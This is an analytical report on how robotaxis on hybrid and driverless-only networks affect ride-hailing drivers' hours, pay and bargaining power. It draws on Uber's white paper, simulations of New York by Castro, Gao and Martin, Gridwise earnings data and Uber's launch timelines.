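Drivers put pressure on Uber mainly by refusing trips, logging off or working for a competitor. A refused $20 trip costs Uber its $6 share if no other car is near, but if one of Uber's own robotaxis is idle nearby, the refusal leaves Uber $10 better off on the earlier assumptions. If Uber kept its own large fleet, drivers would lose the most bargaining power in quiet hours, when many robotaxis would be idle. On a busy Saturday night, when every robotaxi is taken, Uber would still have to pay enough to get drivers to work.

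Selling the cars to investors would help drivers only if the investors also took on the risk of low earnings. If Uber kept $6 from a ride whether a driver or a robotaxi took it, it would have less reason to favour robotaxis. But if it had guaranteed the owners a minimum income, it would save money by sending more rides to underused robotaxis. Fleet owners would also have more bargaining power than drivers, because one company could threaten to withdraw a thousand cars, while a thousand drivers would have to agree to log off together.

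If robotaxi companies bypassed Uber, Uber would depend on human drivers for nearly all its rides. A strike would then hurt it more, but drivers' pay might not rise. Uber would have lost passengers to its competitors, and cheap robotaxi fares could limit what it charged the rest. Drivers also couldn't threaten to leave for a network that uses only driverless cars.

The shortages Szumski describes show that drivers still have some power. Where high fuel prices keep them at home, Uber must pay more or lose rides, but with enough robotaxis it could avoid both.

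## How a hybrid network divides the work between drivers and robotaxis

A hybrid network is one app that sends some riders a human driver and others a robotaxi. Uber's app works this way in Austin and Atlanta. In an April announcement about safety, Uber (2026) described self-driving cars as "operating alongside conventional vehicles". The alternative is a driverless-only network, such as Waymo's own app.

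In a hybrid network, human drivers work in separate cars from the robotaxis, though some press reports have confused this. Sheera (2026), in *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, wrote that hybrid networks "would require human drivers to be seated in robotaxis", but a person in that seat would be a safety operator. The two arrangements create very different amounts of work. A company that put a safety operator in each of 1,000 robotaxis would have to staff every car for every hour it ran. A hybrid network could run the same 1,000 robotaxis with only passengers inside and use any number of human drivers alongside them, unless a law set a minimum, as Uber has proposed.

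### Uber's case for mixing the two

In its white paper, Uber argues that a hybrid network would serve cities better than a driverless-only one and would be easier on drivers. The argument starts from three claims:

- Demand has peaks, and a robotaxi fleet large enough for the busiest hour would stand idle for much of the day.
- Robotaxis cannot serve every place, every kind of weather or every passenger.
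- Human drivers can log on when more people want rides, and log off afterwards.

Uber concludes that a mixed network needs fewer robotaxis, can add them gradually and preserves work for drivers over the long term. The conclusion about robotaxis follows fairly easily from the three claims, but the one about drivers doesn't, because a network can need drivers badly for a few hours a day and hardly at all the rest of the time.

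In a hybrid network, robotaxis are suited to steady demand and human drivers to the peaks. *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), a report that Lyft helped to fund for the Eno Center for Transportation, compares robotaxis to the "baseload" power stations that run all the time on an electricity grid. A company that wants to keep every car busy can't buy enough cars for Saturday night, because many of them would sit idle at other times. Surge pricing can bring out more drivers, but it can't add robotaxis that haven't been built. Prices in San Francisco fit this account. The extra that riders pay for a Waymo there grows in the rush hours, while early in the morning Waymo is cheaper than Uber and Lyft.

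However, peaks in demand protect drivers only while robotaxis are expensive to keep. In the earlier example of a $20 ride, replacing the driver left $14 to pay for the car. At $14 a trip, a robotaxi that made two trips an hour during only four peak hours would bring in $112 a day. A $75,000 car loses about $41 of value a day, so buying one just for the peak would be profitable if its other costs were below $71 a day. If those costs were $200 a day, the car would lose money, and Uber would do better to call a driver.

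*AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, a model of the San Francisco Bay Area from the newsletter Platform Aeronaut, estimates that the most profitable fleet would have about 13,600 robotaxis, slightly fewer than peak demand would require. It assumes that cleaning costs $20 a day and parking $100 a month. Such low daily costs make it worthwhile to own cars that often sit idle. If the estimate is right, drivers there would eventually be left with only the trips that robotaxis couldn't cover at the busiest times.

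The extra cars that a network needs at busy times may not always need drivers. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) models a city in which a platform owns some self-driving cars and rents others from private owners. At busy times the platform raises the rent it offers, more owners send out their cars, and almost every passenger gets a ride. This is still hypothetical, since households could not yet buy such a car when Truslow and Higgins wrote in June 2026.

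Uber's second claim is convincing as far as riders are concerned. Uber says it serves 8,000 US cities that probably won't be workable for robotaxis in the foreseeable future. Robotaxis may also have to stop without warning in a storm or a blackout, and they can't help a passenger with a folding wheelchair. But most of those 8,000 cities must be small, so they may account for a modest share of rides. Uber does not give the share. The lack of robotaxis in those cities also does little for a driver in San Francisco, where Waymo already provided about a fifth of the ride-hailing trips within its service area by June 2025, according to Truslow and Higgins.

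Bad weather provides work on only a few days a year. A driver who was needed only in storms could not earn enough to pay for a car, and would probably not be available when a storm came.

Uber's claim about drivers logging on has the same weakness. Drivers will log on only if they expect to earn more, after the costs of the car, than they could elsewhere. Peak work may be ideal for someone who already owns a car and wants a few hours in the evening. A full-time driver who rents a car by the week also needs the quiet hours, which robotaxis fill most cheaply.

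### What happens to drivers' hours

Suppose a city needs 100 cars for 20 hours of the day and 300 cars for the four peak hours. That makes 2,000 car-hours of work outside the peak and 1,200 during it, or 3,200 in all. At first, human drivers do all of it.

Uber then adds 100 robotaxis and keeps them busy all day. They do 2,400 hours of work, which leaves drivers with 800, all at the peak. Drivers' hours have fallen by 75%, although the network is still hybrid and just as reliable for riders.

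The table shows what happens with other numbers of robotaxis, assuming that they always get the first trips and never stop to charge.

| Robotaxis | Share of the day each is busy | Drivers' hours | Drivers' share of the work | Drivers needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,200 | 100% | 300 |
| 50 | 100% | 2,000 | 63% | 250 |
| 100 | 100% | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| 200 | 58% | 400 | 13% | 100 |
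| 300 | 44% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The first 100 robotaxis each replace 24 hours of drivers' work a day. Each additional robotaxi replaces only four, because it is needed only during the peak. Most of the hours drivers lose are therefore lost to the first 100 robotaxis, which are also the easiest to justify buying.

Counting drivers would hide much of the lost work. With 100 robotaxis, the city still needs 200 drivers at the peak, a third fewer than before, but they would share a quarter of the hours. Uber could still truthfully say that it had kept two-thirds of its peak-time drivers.

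Uber is right that a hybrid network needs fewer robotaxis. A driverless-only network would need 300 to serve this city at its busiest, while the hybrid network needs 100. Austin's hybrid network provides some support for this. The figures in Truslow and Higgins work out to about 36 rides a day for each Waymo car there in mid-2025, against about 18 in San Francisco and 17 in Los Angeles, where Waymo used its own app. However, Austin had only about 100 Waymos, which provided 4% of the city's ride-hailing trips. A fleet that small can stay busy on steady demand alone, like the first 50 robotaxis in the table, so its success doesn't show how a much larger fleet would do.

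Whether drivers benefit from a hybrid network depends on what would happen without one. If Waymo ran 100 robotaxis on its own app and took the same trips, drivers would lose the same 2,400 hours. A hybrid network protects drivers only if it leads to fewer robotaxis across the city. It might, because a robotaxi company that can leave peak demand to drivers has less reason to build enough cars to meet it, but Uber cannot stop a competitor from building 300.

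Growth in demand could restore some of the hours drivers lose. With the fleet fixed at 100 robotaxis, demand would have to rise by 75% at all hours for drivers to get back to 3,200 hours. If Uber added robotaxis as demand grew, a 75% rise would not be enough.

Real robotaxis need time for charging and cleaning, so a city would need more than 100 of them to keep 100 on the road. This hardly changes the result for drivers. Uber says that in California one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers are part-time. Truslow and Higgins cite state data from 2019 and 2020 showing that drivers worked four to five hours a day on average. A robotaxi that is busy for 20 hours a day would work as many hours as four to five of those drivers.

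### Who is first in line for a trip

Dispatch priority is the rule that determines whether a driver or a robotaxi gets a trip when both could take it. It matters most in quiet hours, when there are more cars than riders. It also affects which trips drivers get. A trip that starts nearby and ends somewhere busy, where the next passenger is waiting, is better for a driver than one that ends at the edge of the city and means an unpaid drive back.

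In the example, suppose 100 drivers stay logged on outside the peak alongside the 100 robotaxis. If the robotaxis have priority, the drivers earn nothing for those 20 hours. If the app treats every car alike, drivers get half the trips, and their total rises from 800 hours to 1,800. The robotaxis would then sit idle for half the off-peak hours. Uber would want to avoid that if it owned the cars.

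Uber can also give robotaxis priority through prices. Discounting robotaxi rides in the city centre would draw passengers to them without a rule that puts drivers second.

### The New York simulation

Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin simulated what might happen if a ride-hailing company added robotaxis in New York. They used about 1.1 million Uber, Lyft and Via trips from workdays in January 2020, between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. With 13,000 human drivers and no robotaxis, 93% of people who requested a ride got one, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum*. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, 84% did.

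Outlying areas lost more service than central ones. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island. Waits grew by about one minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. The researchers assumed that riders would cancel after 20 minutes, so those suburbs would have hardly any service.

This happened because drivers left faster than robotaxis arrived. The company in the simulation tries to maximize profit, so it steers passengers to robotaxis, which have no drivers to pay. Drivers' earnings fall, some quit, and the city ends up with fewer cars. The final drop from 93% to 84% came with 4,000 fewer vehicles on the road, so it doesn't measure how well robotaxis drive.

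Gao (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the study, gives the mathematics. Drivers keep joining or leaving until their hourly earnings match what they could make elsewhere:

Number of drivers = drivers' share of fares × hourly fares from human-driven rides ÷ hourly earnings elsewhere

Gao assumed that drivers kept 75% of fares and could earn $33 an hour elsewhere, so each driver needed to bring in $44 an hour in fares to stay. Before any robotaxis arrived, the company's best price was $75 for each hour of riding, so drivers had to carry passengers about 59% of the time. If priority keeps a robotaxi busy 90% of the time at the same price, it collects $67.50 an hour. That would have supported about one and a half drivers, so adding one robotaxi removes more than one driver.

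In the theoretical part of the work, which omits most details of a real city, service changes in three stages. It falls at first because the company gives robotaxis full priority. When losing more drivers would cost too much revenue, the company reduces that priority, and for a while each new robotaxi replaces exactly one driver. Once all the drivers have left, each new robotaxi adds to the total number of vehicles, and service recovers.

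The thesis reports a larger loss of service than UCLA's summary does. It starts with 14,000 drivers serving 90.2% of requests. With 8,000 robotaxis, almost all the drivers have left and the company serves 68.7%. The share served falls by about 31 percentage points in Central Harlem and about eight in Times Square. Waiting times rise by three minutes or less. The two accounts agree that service gets worse and on who suffers most, but the gap between UCLA's 84% and the thesis's 68.7% is a reason not to treat either as a forecast for New York.

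The result also depends on what robotaxis cost and how riders feel about them. Gao changed one assumption at a time and compared service without robotaxis to service with 8,000 of them.

| Assumption | Change in share of requests served |
|---|---|
| Main version: robotaxis cost nothing to run, riders have no preference, drivers get 75% of fares | −21.6 points |
| Robotaxis cost $40 per hour of riding to run | −15.8 points |
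| Robotaxis cost $60 per hour of riding to run | +4.0 points |
| Riders value a robotaxi ride at $60 an hour less | +4.4 points |
| Drivers get 60% of fares | −10.2 points |
| Drivers get 50% of fares | +18.3 points |

Service improves once robotaxis cost $60 an hour to run. At the original $75 price, a driver costs the company only about $56, so it has no reason to push drivers out. The large gain in the last row is less encouraging than it looks because the company served only 46.6% of requests before it added robotaxis. Few drivers would work for 50% of fares, and the robotaxis filled part of the gap.

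Two limits of the study matter for Uber's argument. It takes the number of robotaxis as given, and the company decides how to use them without considering the cost of buying them. It also covers only two hours in the middle of the day. Gao repeated it for the morning rush and again found that service fell, but neither version lets drivers log on for a peak and go home afterwards. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how priority affects drivers while demand is steady, but only weak evidence of whether a city would still need them on a Saturday night.

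Another result in the thesis shows how much the need for drivers depends on those peaks. In the version with one district and steady demand, the company replaces every driver if the hourly cost of owning a robotaxi is below a threshold. When both kinds of ride have the same price and robotaxis cost nothing extra to run, the threshold equals what drivers could earn elsewhere, which is $33 an hour in the simulation. The $75,000 car with $200 of other daily costs comes to about $10 an hour if it is available all day, so at that cost a company would have no use for drivers in a city where demand never varied. If the same car were useful for only four hours a day, it would cost about $60 for each of those hours, and a driver would be cheaper.

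### Do other models agree?

In most of this research, a company commits to robotaxis in advance and drivers join when the pay is good enough. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a November paper on privately owned self-driving cars, describes this set-up. The models' conclusions differ mainly because of their assumptions about idle cars, robotaxi costs and who controls dispatch.

*Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) supports the New York findings. In its model, without regulation, robotaxis replace drivers and areas with poor service fall further behind. Gao's thesis, in a separate chapter on companies that mix their own workers or machines with contractors, finds that mixing is never the most profitable choice if the company has to treat both groups equally. This counts against having drivers and robotaxis work together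 on equal terms. However, a company that is short of drivers may do better by giving them priority over robotaxis.

A much earlier model, from *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (2019), suggests that priority might not matter. It compares three rules: offering trips to robotaxis first, offering them to drivers first, and dividing them in proportion to the number of each. All three give the company the same maximum profit, because when profit is highest every car has a passenger and the order makes no difference. This may describe a busy evening well, but it doesn't fit a quiet Monday well, when cars outnumber riders.

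Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, modelled cases in which robotaxis led a company to hire more drivers at higher effective wages. Drivers choose where to wait for their own benefit, which can leave some districts short of cars and others with too many. A company can send its robotaxis wherever it likes and so influence where drivers go. If the whole network then works better, drivers can share in the gain. But robotaxis also make drivers easier to replace, and whether drivers end up better or worse off depends on the cost of the robotaxis and on the dispatch rule. Harm to drivers therefore isn't inevitable, though the result doesn't show that the favourable cases are common.

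Raising drivers' pay may not protect them either. Castro and Frazelle (2024), in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*, found that higher wages could leave fewer drivers working, because the company responded by acquiring more robotaxis, which took trips from the remaining drivers. Uber makes a related warning in its white paper that robotaxi operators may favour cities with high labour costs, where replacing drivers saves the most money. Uber has an interest in arguing that expensive protections backfire, but Castro and Frazelle's model gives the argument some independent support.

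Truslow and Higgins are the most optimistic about hybrid networks, partly because of modelling from the Yale School of Management. The modelling suggests that when robotaxis and drivers work through separate apps, the robotaxi app draws riders away, drivers leave and prices rise. In the model, only a competitive market with both on a shared platform ensured lower prices. A shared app with a single robotaxi supplier would not meet that condition. Lower prices would benefit riders, but drivers could still end up with fewer hours.

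The division of work also depends on who owns the robotaxis. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* compares four ways of combining robotaxis with human contractors, including some in which a separate company supplies the cars. According to Gao's summary of an earlier version of the paper, a platform that doesn't own the robotaxis may leave them underused so that drivers earn enough to stay. This would suit drivers but not the company that paid for the cars. The researchers proposed a contract that gives robotaxis priority. Uber's fleet partners could ask for similar terms, which would affect drivers in much the same way as guaranteeing the cars' owners an income.

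## What robotaxis have done to drivers' work and pay so far

Most of the real-world evidence on robotaxis and drivers' pay comes from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. During 2025, drivers' hourly pay fell in several of these cities while it rose across the United States as a whole. Whether robotaxis caused the declines is much less certain, and by mid-2026 drivers' earnings in San Francisco were rising.

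### How drivers can lose work

Displacement, the loss of paid work to robotaxis, can take several forms, and each shows up in different data.

| Form of displacement | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Fewer trips | Counts of human-driven trips, for the whole city and per driver |
| Lower utilisation | App records of time spent waiting and time spent on trips |
| Lower hourly earnings | Pay divided by all hours worked, including waiting, ideally after car costs |
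| Longer hours for the same income | Weekly hours and income for the same drivers over time |
| Leaving the work | Numbers of active drivers, or tax records that follow people into other jobs |

Neither weekly income nor average hourly pay is enough to show whether drivers are losing work or pay. According to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, an analysis of drivers' own trip records, American drivers grossed an average of $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026, or about $976 for a 40-hour week before car costs. If hourly pay fell by 5%, a driver could earn the same amount by working about 42 hours, so weekly income alone would not show the loss. If some drivers quit instead, the rest would get more trips each, and average hourly pay might recover even though fewer people were earning money from driving.

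### Uber's comparison of five cities

In its white paper, Uber reports that drivers' utilisation and hourly earnings fell during 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with driverless-only networks. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where Uber's app offered both human-driven and driverless rides, it reports that trips rose and earnings "stayed consistent". Uber presents this as evidence that hybrid networks are better for drivers.

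The paper gives no figures for any of the five cities and doesn't specify whether "earnings" means hourly or weekly pay, or whether "trips" includes robotaxi trips. Including robotaxi trips could hide a drop in drivers' work. If drivers in a city went from 1,000,000 trips to 980,000 while robotaxis added 40,000, total trips would rise by 2% and drivers' trips would fall by 2%. Steady earnings could also mean that drivers were falling behind, since hourly pay rose by about 2% nationwide in 2025.

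The cities also had very different numbers of robotaxis. Waymo had more than 600 cars in Los Angeles by October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Austin had about 100 that summer and that Atlanta's service had started in June with a few dozen. Fleets as small as Austin's and Atlanta's would have had little effect on most drivers, whichever app they used.

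Phoenix is a poor example of a hybrid network because Waymo also offered rides there through its own app, so drivers faced the same kind of competitor as those in San Francisco. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had left Uber's app in Phoenix, ending a three-year pilot, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026).

Regulation and demand also differ. California drivers, for example, have an earnings floor under Proposition 22. PYMNTS reported that Uber warned investors in February 2026 not to extrapolate from San Francisco, because its regulation and demographics are unusual. If Uber is right, San Francisco is also a weak basis for predicting how robotaxis will affect drivers elsewhere.

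Uber also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it is lobbying for laws that would require hybrid networks. Its comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't show that hybrid networks protect drivers, because Austin and Atlanta also had far fewer robotaxis, which alone could explain the pattern.

### What drivers' pay records show

Gridwise has published several comparisons between robotaxi cities and the country as a whole, using a database of more than 800 million trips. They cover drivers' gross pay, before fuel and car expenses. The drivers in the data may not be typical, and the comparisons can't separate the effect of robotaxis from that of other local changes, but they provide the numbers that Uber's white paper leaves out.

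The earliest figures cover July 2024 to July 2025 and come from *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, an article on The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers. The article reports changes in hourly pay and utilisation, which the last column of this table combines into a rough estimate of the change in pay per hour spent on trips. The estimate treats the utilisation figures as percentage changes rather than percentage points, but the direction of each result would be the same either way.

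| Area | How riders booked a Waymo | Hourly pay | Utilisation | Pay per hour on trips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Waymo's app | −6.9% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Los Angeles | Waymo's app | −4.7% | −8.6% | +4.3% |
| Phoenix | Both apps | −3.8% | +1.4% | −5.1% |
| Austin | Uber's app | −5.3% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| Nationwide | – | +1.0% | −2.9% | +4.0% |

Hourly pay fell in all four cities, including hybrid Austin. This conflicts with Uber's account of steady earnings there, at least for that year.

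The reasons for the fall seem to differ between Los Angeles and Austin. In Los Angeles, pay for time on trips rose about as much as it did nationwide, so the whole loss came from longer waits, as would be expected if a competitor were taking drivers' passengers. In Austin, drivers spent slightly more of their time on trips but earned less for that time. Cuts to incentives are unlikely to explain Austin's difference from the national trend, because incentives per trip fell by about 33% there, compared with about 47% nationwide.

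Waymo can't easily explain all of the fall in Austin drivers' hourly pay either. Even if drivers would otherwise have done every Waymo trip there, they would have lost only about 4% of their work, but their hourly pay fell about six percentage points behind the national trend.

Gridwise (2026) updated the comparison in January, adding Atlanta and data up to the end of 2025. Drivers in the five cities completed 5.32% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.56% fewer nationwide. In Los Angeles, the drop was nearly 10%. Hourly pay fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. It did not fall in Austin or Atlanta.

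These results fit Uber's comparison much better than the earlier results did. But Quartz reported that hourly base pay, which excludes bonuses and incentives, fell in Austin. In Atlanta, a union representing Uber and Lyft drivers says Waymo is driving down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

The drop in trips per hour also overstates how much longer drivers waited. Quartz reported that utilisation, the share of drivers' time spent on trips, fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities, only slightly more than the 2.1% fall nationwide. If drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour but spent only 2.5% less of their time on trips, the average trip must have taken about 3% longer. Robotaxis could have caused this if they took short rides and left the longer ones to drivers, but so could traffic or a change in what riders wanted.

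Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter two years earlier. In San Francisco, the median fee that Uber and Lyft kept from a trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median price stayed at $16.95. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter.

Competition from Waymo could explain this. If Uber and Lyft can't raise prices without losing riders to Waymo, but still have to pay drivers enough to keep them, they have to take a smaller cut of fares. Drivers could benefit for a while. But the 16% figure is weak evidence that robotaxis raised hourly pay, because quarterly earnings also rise when people work more hours, and nationwide hourly pay rose by 7.3% in the second of those two years alone.

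The share of the fare that platforms kept fell by 46% in San Francisco but only 3% in Los Angeles, although both cities have driverless-only competition. It fell by 29% in Atlanta, which has a hybrid network. The type of network does not explain these differences well. A Gridwise analysis reported in October found that Los Angeles drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

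Surveys of drivers provide little evidence about pay. In an informal YouTube poll by The Rideshare Guy that drew more than 1,000 votes, a third of respondents were worried about their livelihoods, but anyone watching the channel could vote, and the poll didn't measure income. The site also interviewed several experienced drivers in Austin, some of whom reported earning 30–40% less than a year before. The city's average fall was 5.3%. Drivers who worked mainly in Waymo's service area may have lost much more than average, but a fleet of 100 cars could not have caused losses of 30–40% across the city.

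### Where Waymo's passengers come from

Robotaxis are most likely to affect drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo had about 16% of the ride-hailing market in February 2026 and Uber had about 62%. If the total number of rides had stayed the same, Waymo's share would mean about 16% fewer trips for drivers. The market would have had to grow by about 19% for drivers to keep all their trips.

Other estimates of Waymo's share are higher. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gives 27% for mid-2025, citing YipitData, a company that analyses consumer spending. The estimates probably differ because they cover different areas or count different things. Waymo is unlikely to have shrunk, since its rides in California rose by 50% between September 2025 and September 2026.

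Waymo has a much smaller share of rides in California as a whole. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state regulator's records for September 2026. Uber and Lyft together provide roughly 25 million to 27 million rides a month in the state, according to Donnelly, a blogger citing the same regulator. That would give Waymo between 5% and 6% of the three companies' rides, although the Uber and Lyft figure is older and less reliable.

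Los Angeles is harder to explain because it had the steepest fall in trips per hour at the end of 2025, yet few people there seem to use robotaxis. The USC Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026 and found that only a small minority had used services such as Waymo, far fewer than had used Uber or Lyft. The survey covered the whole county, but Waymo served only part of it, so drivers in Waymo's service area could have faced much more competition than the survey suggests. Still, if robotaxis were the main reason for lower pay, San Francisco would probably have had the larger fall.

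Drivers lose a trip to Waymo only if the passenger would otherwise have ordered a human-driven ride. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used card-spending data to show that Uber had lost market share to Waymo in several cities, most of all in San Francisco. But Uber could lose share without losing trips if Waymo attracted new riders or got people to ride more often.

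YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tested this with emailed receipts from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It followed 268 established Uber riders who started using Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 and 9,493 who never used it, and compared their rides in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026.

Uber trips fell by 13.8% among people who adopted Waymo and by 13.2% among those who didn't. The adopters' total rides, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 over six months. Waymo appears to have added rides without taking many from Uber.

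Waymo may still be taking rides that would have gone to human drivers. People who try Waymo may need more rides than before, perhaps because they started a new job or sold a car, and might otherwise have taken those extra rides with Uber. Based on YipitData's figures, the adopters' combined rides on Lyft and Waymo rose from about 4.2 to 9.3. Without Waymo, human drivers might have provided most of those five extra rides or almost none. The adopters were also unusually heavy Uber users, so later customers may behave differently.

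Some evidence suggests that a larger supply of cars can create demand. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines a natural experiment at Lyft in which a change affected how much drivers worked. When drivers were more active, riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. Robotaxis on Uber's app could have a similar effect, which would support Uber's claim that they increase demand in Austin and Atlanta. Robotaxis on Waymo's app could instead reduce demand for Uber's drivers. If some drivers quit and waits grew longer, riders would have less reason to open Uber's app.

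### Does one robotaxi replace four drivers?

The white paper's estimate that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers is plausible, but most of those drivers work part-time. Together, the four do about as much work as two full-time workers.

A robotaxi that is online for 20 hours a day is available for 140 hours a week. The average driver spends about 20 hours a week on the app, based on Uber's worldwide figures and the earlier assumptions about how long drivers in each group work. Measured by hours online, one robotaxi therefore equals about seven drivers, or three and a half full-time jobs of 40 hours a week.

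A robotaxi on a driverless-only network completes fewer trips per hour online than a human driver does. Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles averaged roughly 120 rides a week in mid-2025. Gridwise's national averages of $24.41 an hour and $15.78 a trip imply that a human driver completes about 1.55 trips per working hour, so a driver would need about 79 hours to match that weekly total.

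| Basis for the estimate | Hours of drivers' work per week | Drivers working 20 hours | Jobs of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi online for 20 hours a day | 140 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 17.5 rides a day (California, mid-2025) | 79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 36 rides a day (Austin, mid-2025) | 163 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

The middle row matches Uber's figure almost exactly. Waymo's national totals give a similar result. Fortune (2026) put Waymo's fleet at around 3,000 cars in March, when it was giving about 400,000 rides a week. That is about 133 rides per car a week, or about 86 hours of a driver's work. These are rough estimates because they combine a national average for drivers with Waymo's results in particular cities.

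The Austin row is awkward for Uber, which presents busy robotaxis as an advantage of hybrid networks, because a busier robotaxi takes more rides that drivers could have given. Halving the number of robotaxis would leave drivers with no more work if each one gave twice as many rides.

None of these ratios measures how many drivers lose work. Javi Correoso, Uber's policy chief, told a Washington DC Council roundtable that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. That claim is stronger than the one in the white paper. If people would not otherwise have taken half of a robotaxi's rides in a car with a driver, the robotaxi would displace about 40 hours of work a week, equal to one full-time job or two part-time jobs.

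The same ratio could result from 80 drivers each working one hour less or from two full-time drivers quitting, with very different consequences for the people involved. It does not necessarily mean that four particular people would lose all their work.

### Drivers who leave

Average pay is a poor guide to how many drivers have quit, because those who leave no longer count towards the average. Suppose five drivers earn $20 an hour and five earn $28, for an average of $24. If three of the lower-paid drivers quit, the average rises to about $25.70 without anyone getting a raise.

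Taxi drivers faced similar competition when Uber arrived. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Driving the Gig Economy*, found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade after ride-hailing reached their city, while high earners were little affected. Both groups also lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities. If robotaxis affect Uber drivers in the same way, the lowest earners will leave first, and the average pay of those who stay will understate the harm.

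Steady hourly pay in Austin or rising pay in San Francisco could be compatible with a large loss of work, because drivers may join or leave as their expected earnings change. An, Garin and Kovak found that food delivery drivers spent more unpaid time waiting and travelled further between jobs after a minimum-pay reform. They attribute this to higher pay attracting more drivers, until finding work became so slow that expected earnings returned to their old level. Robotaxis could instead cause drivers to leave until those who remained earned about as much as before, as in Gao's simulation of New York.

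A better test would follow the same drivers before and after robotaxis arrived, including those who quit. It could compare drivers who usually worked just inside Waymo's service area with those who worked just outside it. It would have to account for drivers crossing the boundary, because they would spread the losses to both groups. Waymo's planned expansion from five California counties to 18, which the state approved in August 2026, is a good opportunity for such a study. Researchers could also check whether drivers' longer trips and pay recovered when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months that year.

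Uber records when its drivers log on, how long they wait and when they stop working for it. In its white paper, it promised to work with independent researchers on how robotaxis affect drivers and to support studies of individual cities.

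## When Uber says robotaxis will arrive, and how long drivers will remain

How much work drivers lose depends on how many robotaxis arrive, how quickly and in which cities. Uber has given launch dates for particular cities, targets for the number of driverless cars on its app, and forecasts of how long it will need human drivers. It takes only months to see whether Uber has met a launch date, but the forecasts run into the 2040s.

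### Launch dates

In November 2025, Uber expected to have robotaxis in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, TipRanks reported. On Uber's earnings call the following August, Khosrowshahi said robotaxis were operating in seven cities and the company was on track to reach its raised target of 15 by the end of the year.

He didn't name the seven cities. S&P Global Mobility listed eight in April, but Waymo's cars had since left Uber's app in Phoenix, which leaves Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Las Vegas, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh.

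Uber needed eight new cities in less than five months to reach 15. The launches that Khosrowshahi listed for the rest of the year would add only four: the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. Las Vegas was also on the list, but Uber already offered Motional's cars there. He said there were "potentially more" to come.

The Bay Area launch has since slipped. On 24 November 2026 Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced that they expected to start commercial service there in the first quarter of 2027, Gil reported. If London, Tokyo and Zagreb all opened on time, the city count would be 10, the original target. Uber would need five more cities in 2026 to reach 15.

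The table lists the launches for which Uber and its partners have given dates. Wayve is a British developer of driving software, Baidu and Pony are Chinese developers, and Verne is a Croatian robotaxi company.

| Place | Cars or technology from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Began in November 2026 |
| London | Wayve; Baidu | By the end of 2026 |
| Tokyo | Wayve | By the end of 2026 |
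| Zagreb | Pony and Verne | By the end of 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Lucid and Nuro | First quarter of 2027 |
| Houston | Lucid and Nuro | Later in 2027 |
| Los Angeles | Zoox; Nvidia | 2027 |
| San Francisco | Nvidia | 2027 |
| San Francisco and Miami | Rivian | Perhaps 2028 |
| 28 cities worldwide | Nvidia | By 2028 |

Khosrowshahi's figure of 28 cities covers only cars that use Nvidia's technology. The total for Uber's whole network could be higher, because other partners may operate in different cities.

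Three of these launches are in the San Francisco area and two are in Los Angeles, and Waymo already operates in both places. Drivers in San Francisco could therefore be competing with robotaxis from at least four developers by the end of 2028, while drivers in most of Uber's 15,000 cities would face none.

### What counts as a live city

Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber tracks the number of cities where it is live "both with vehicle operators and then without". A city can therefore count towards the 15 even if every robotaxi in it still has a safety operator. At that stage the service is too expensive to grow very large.

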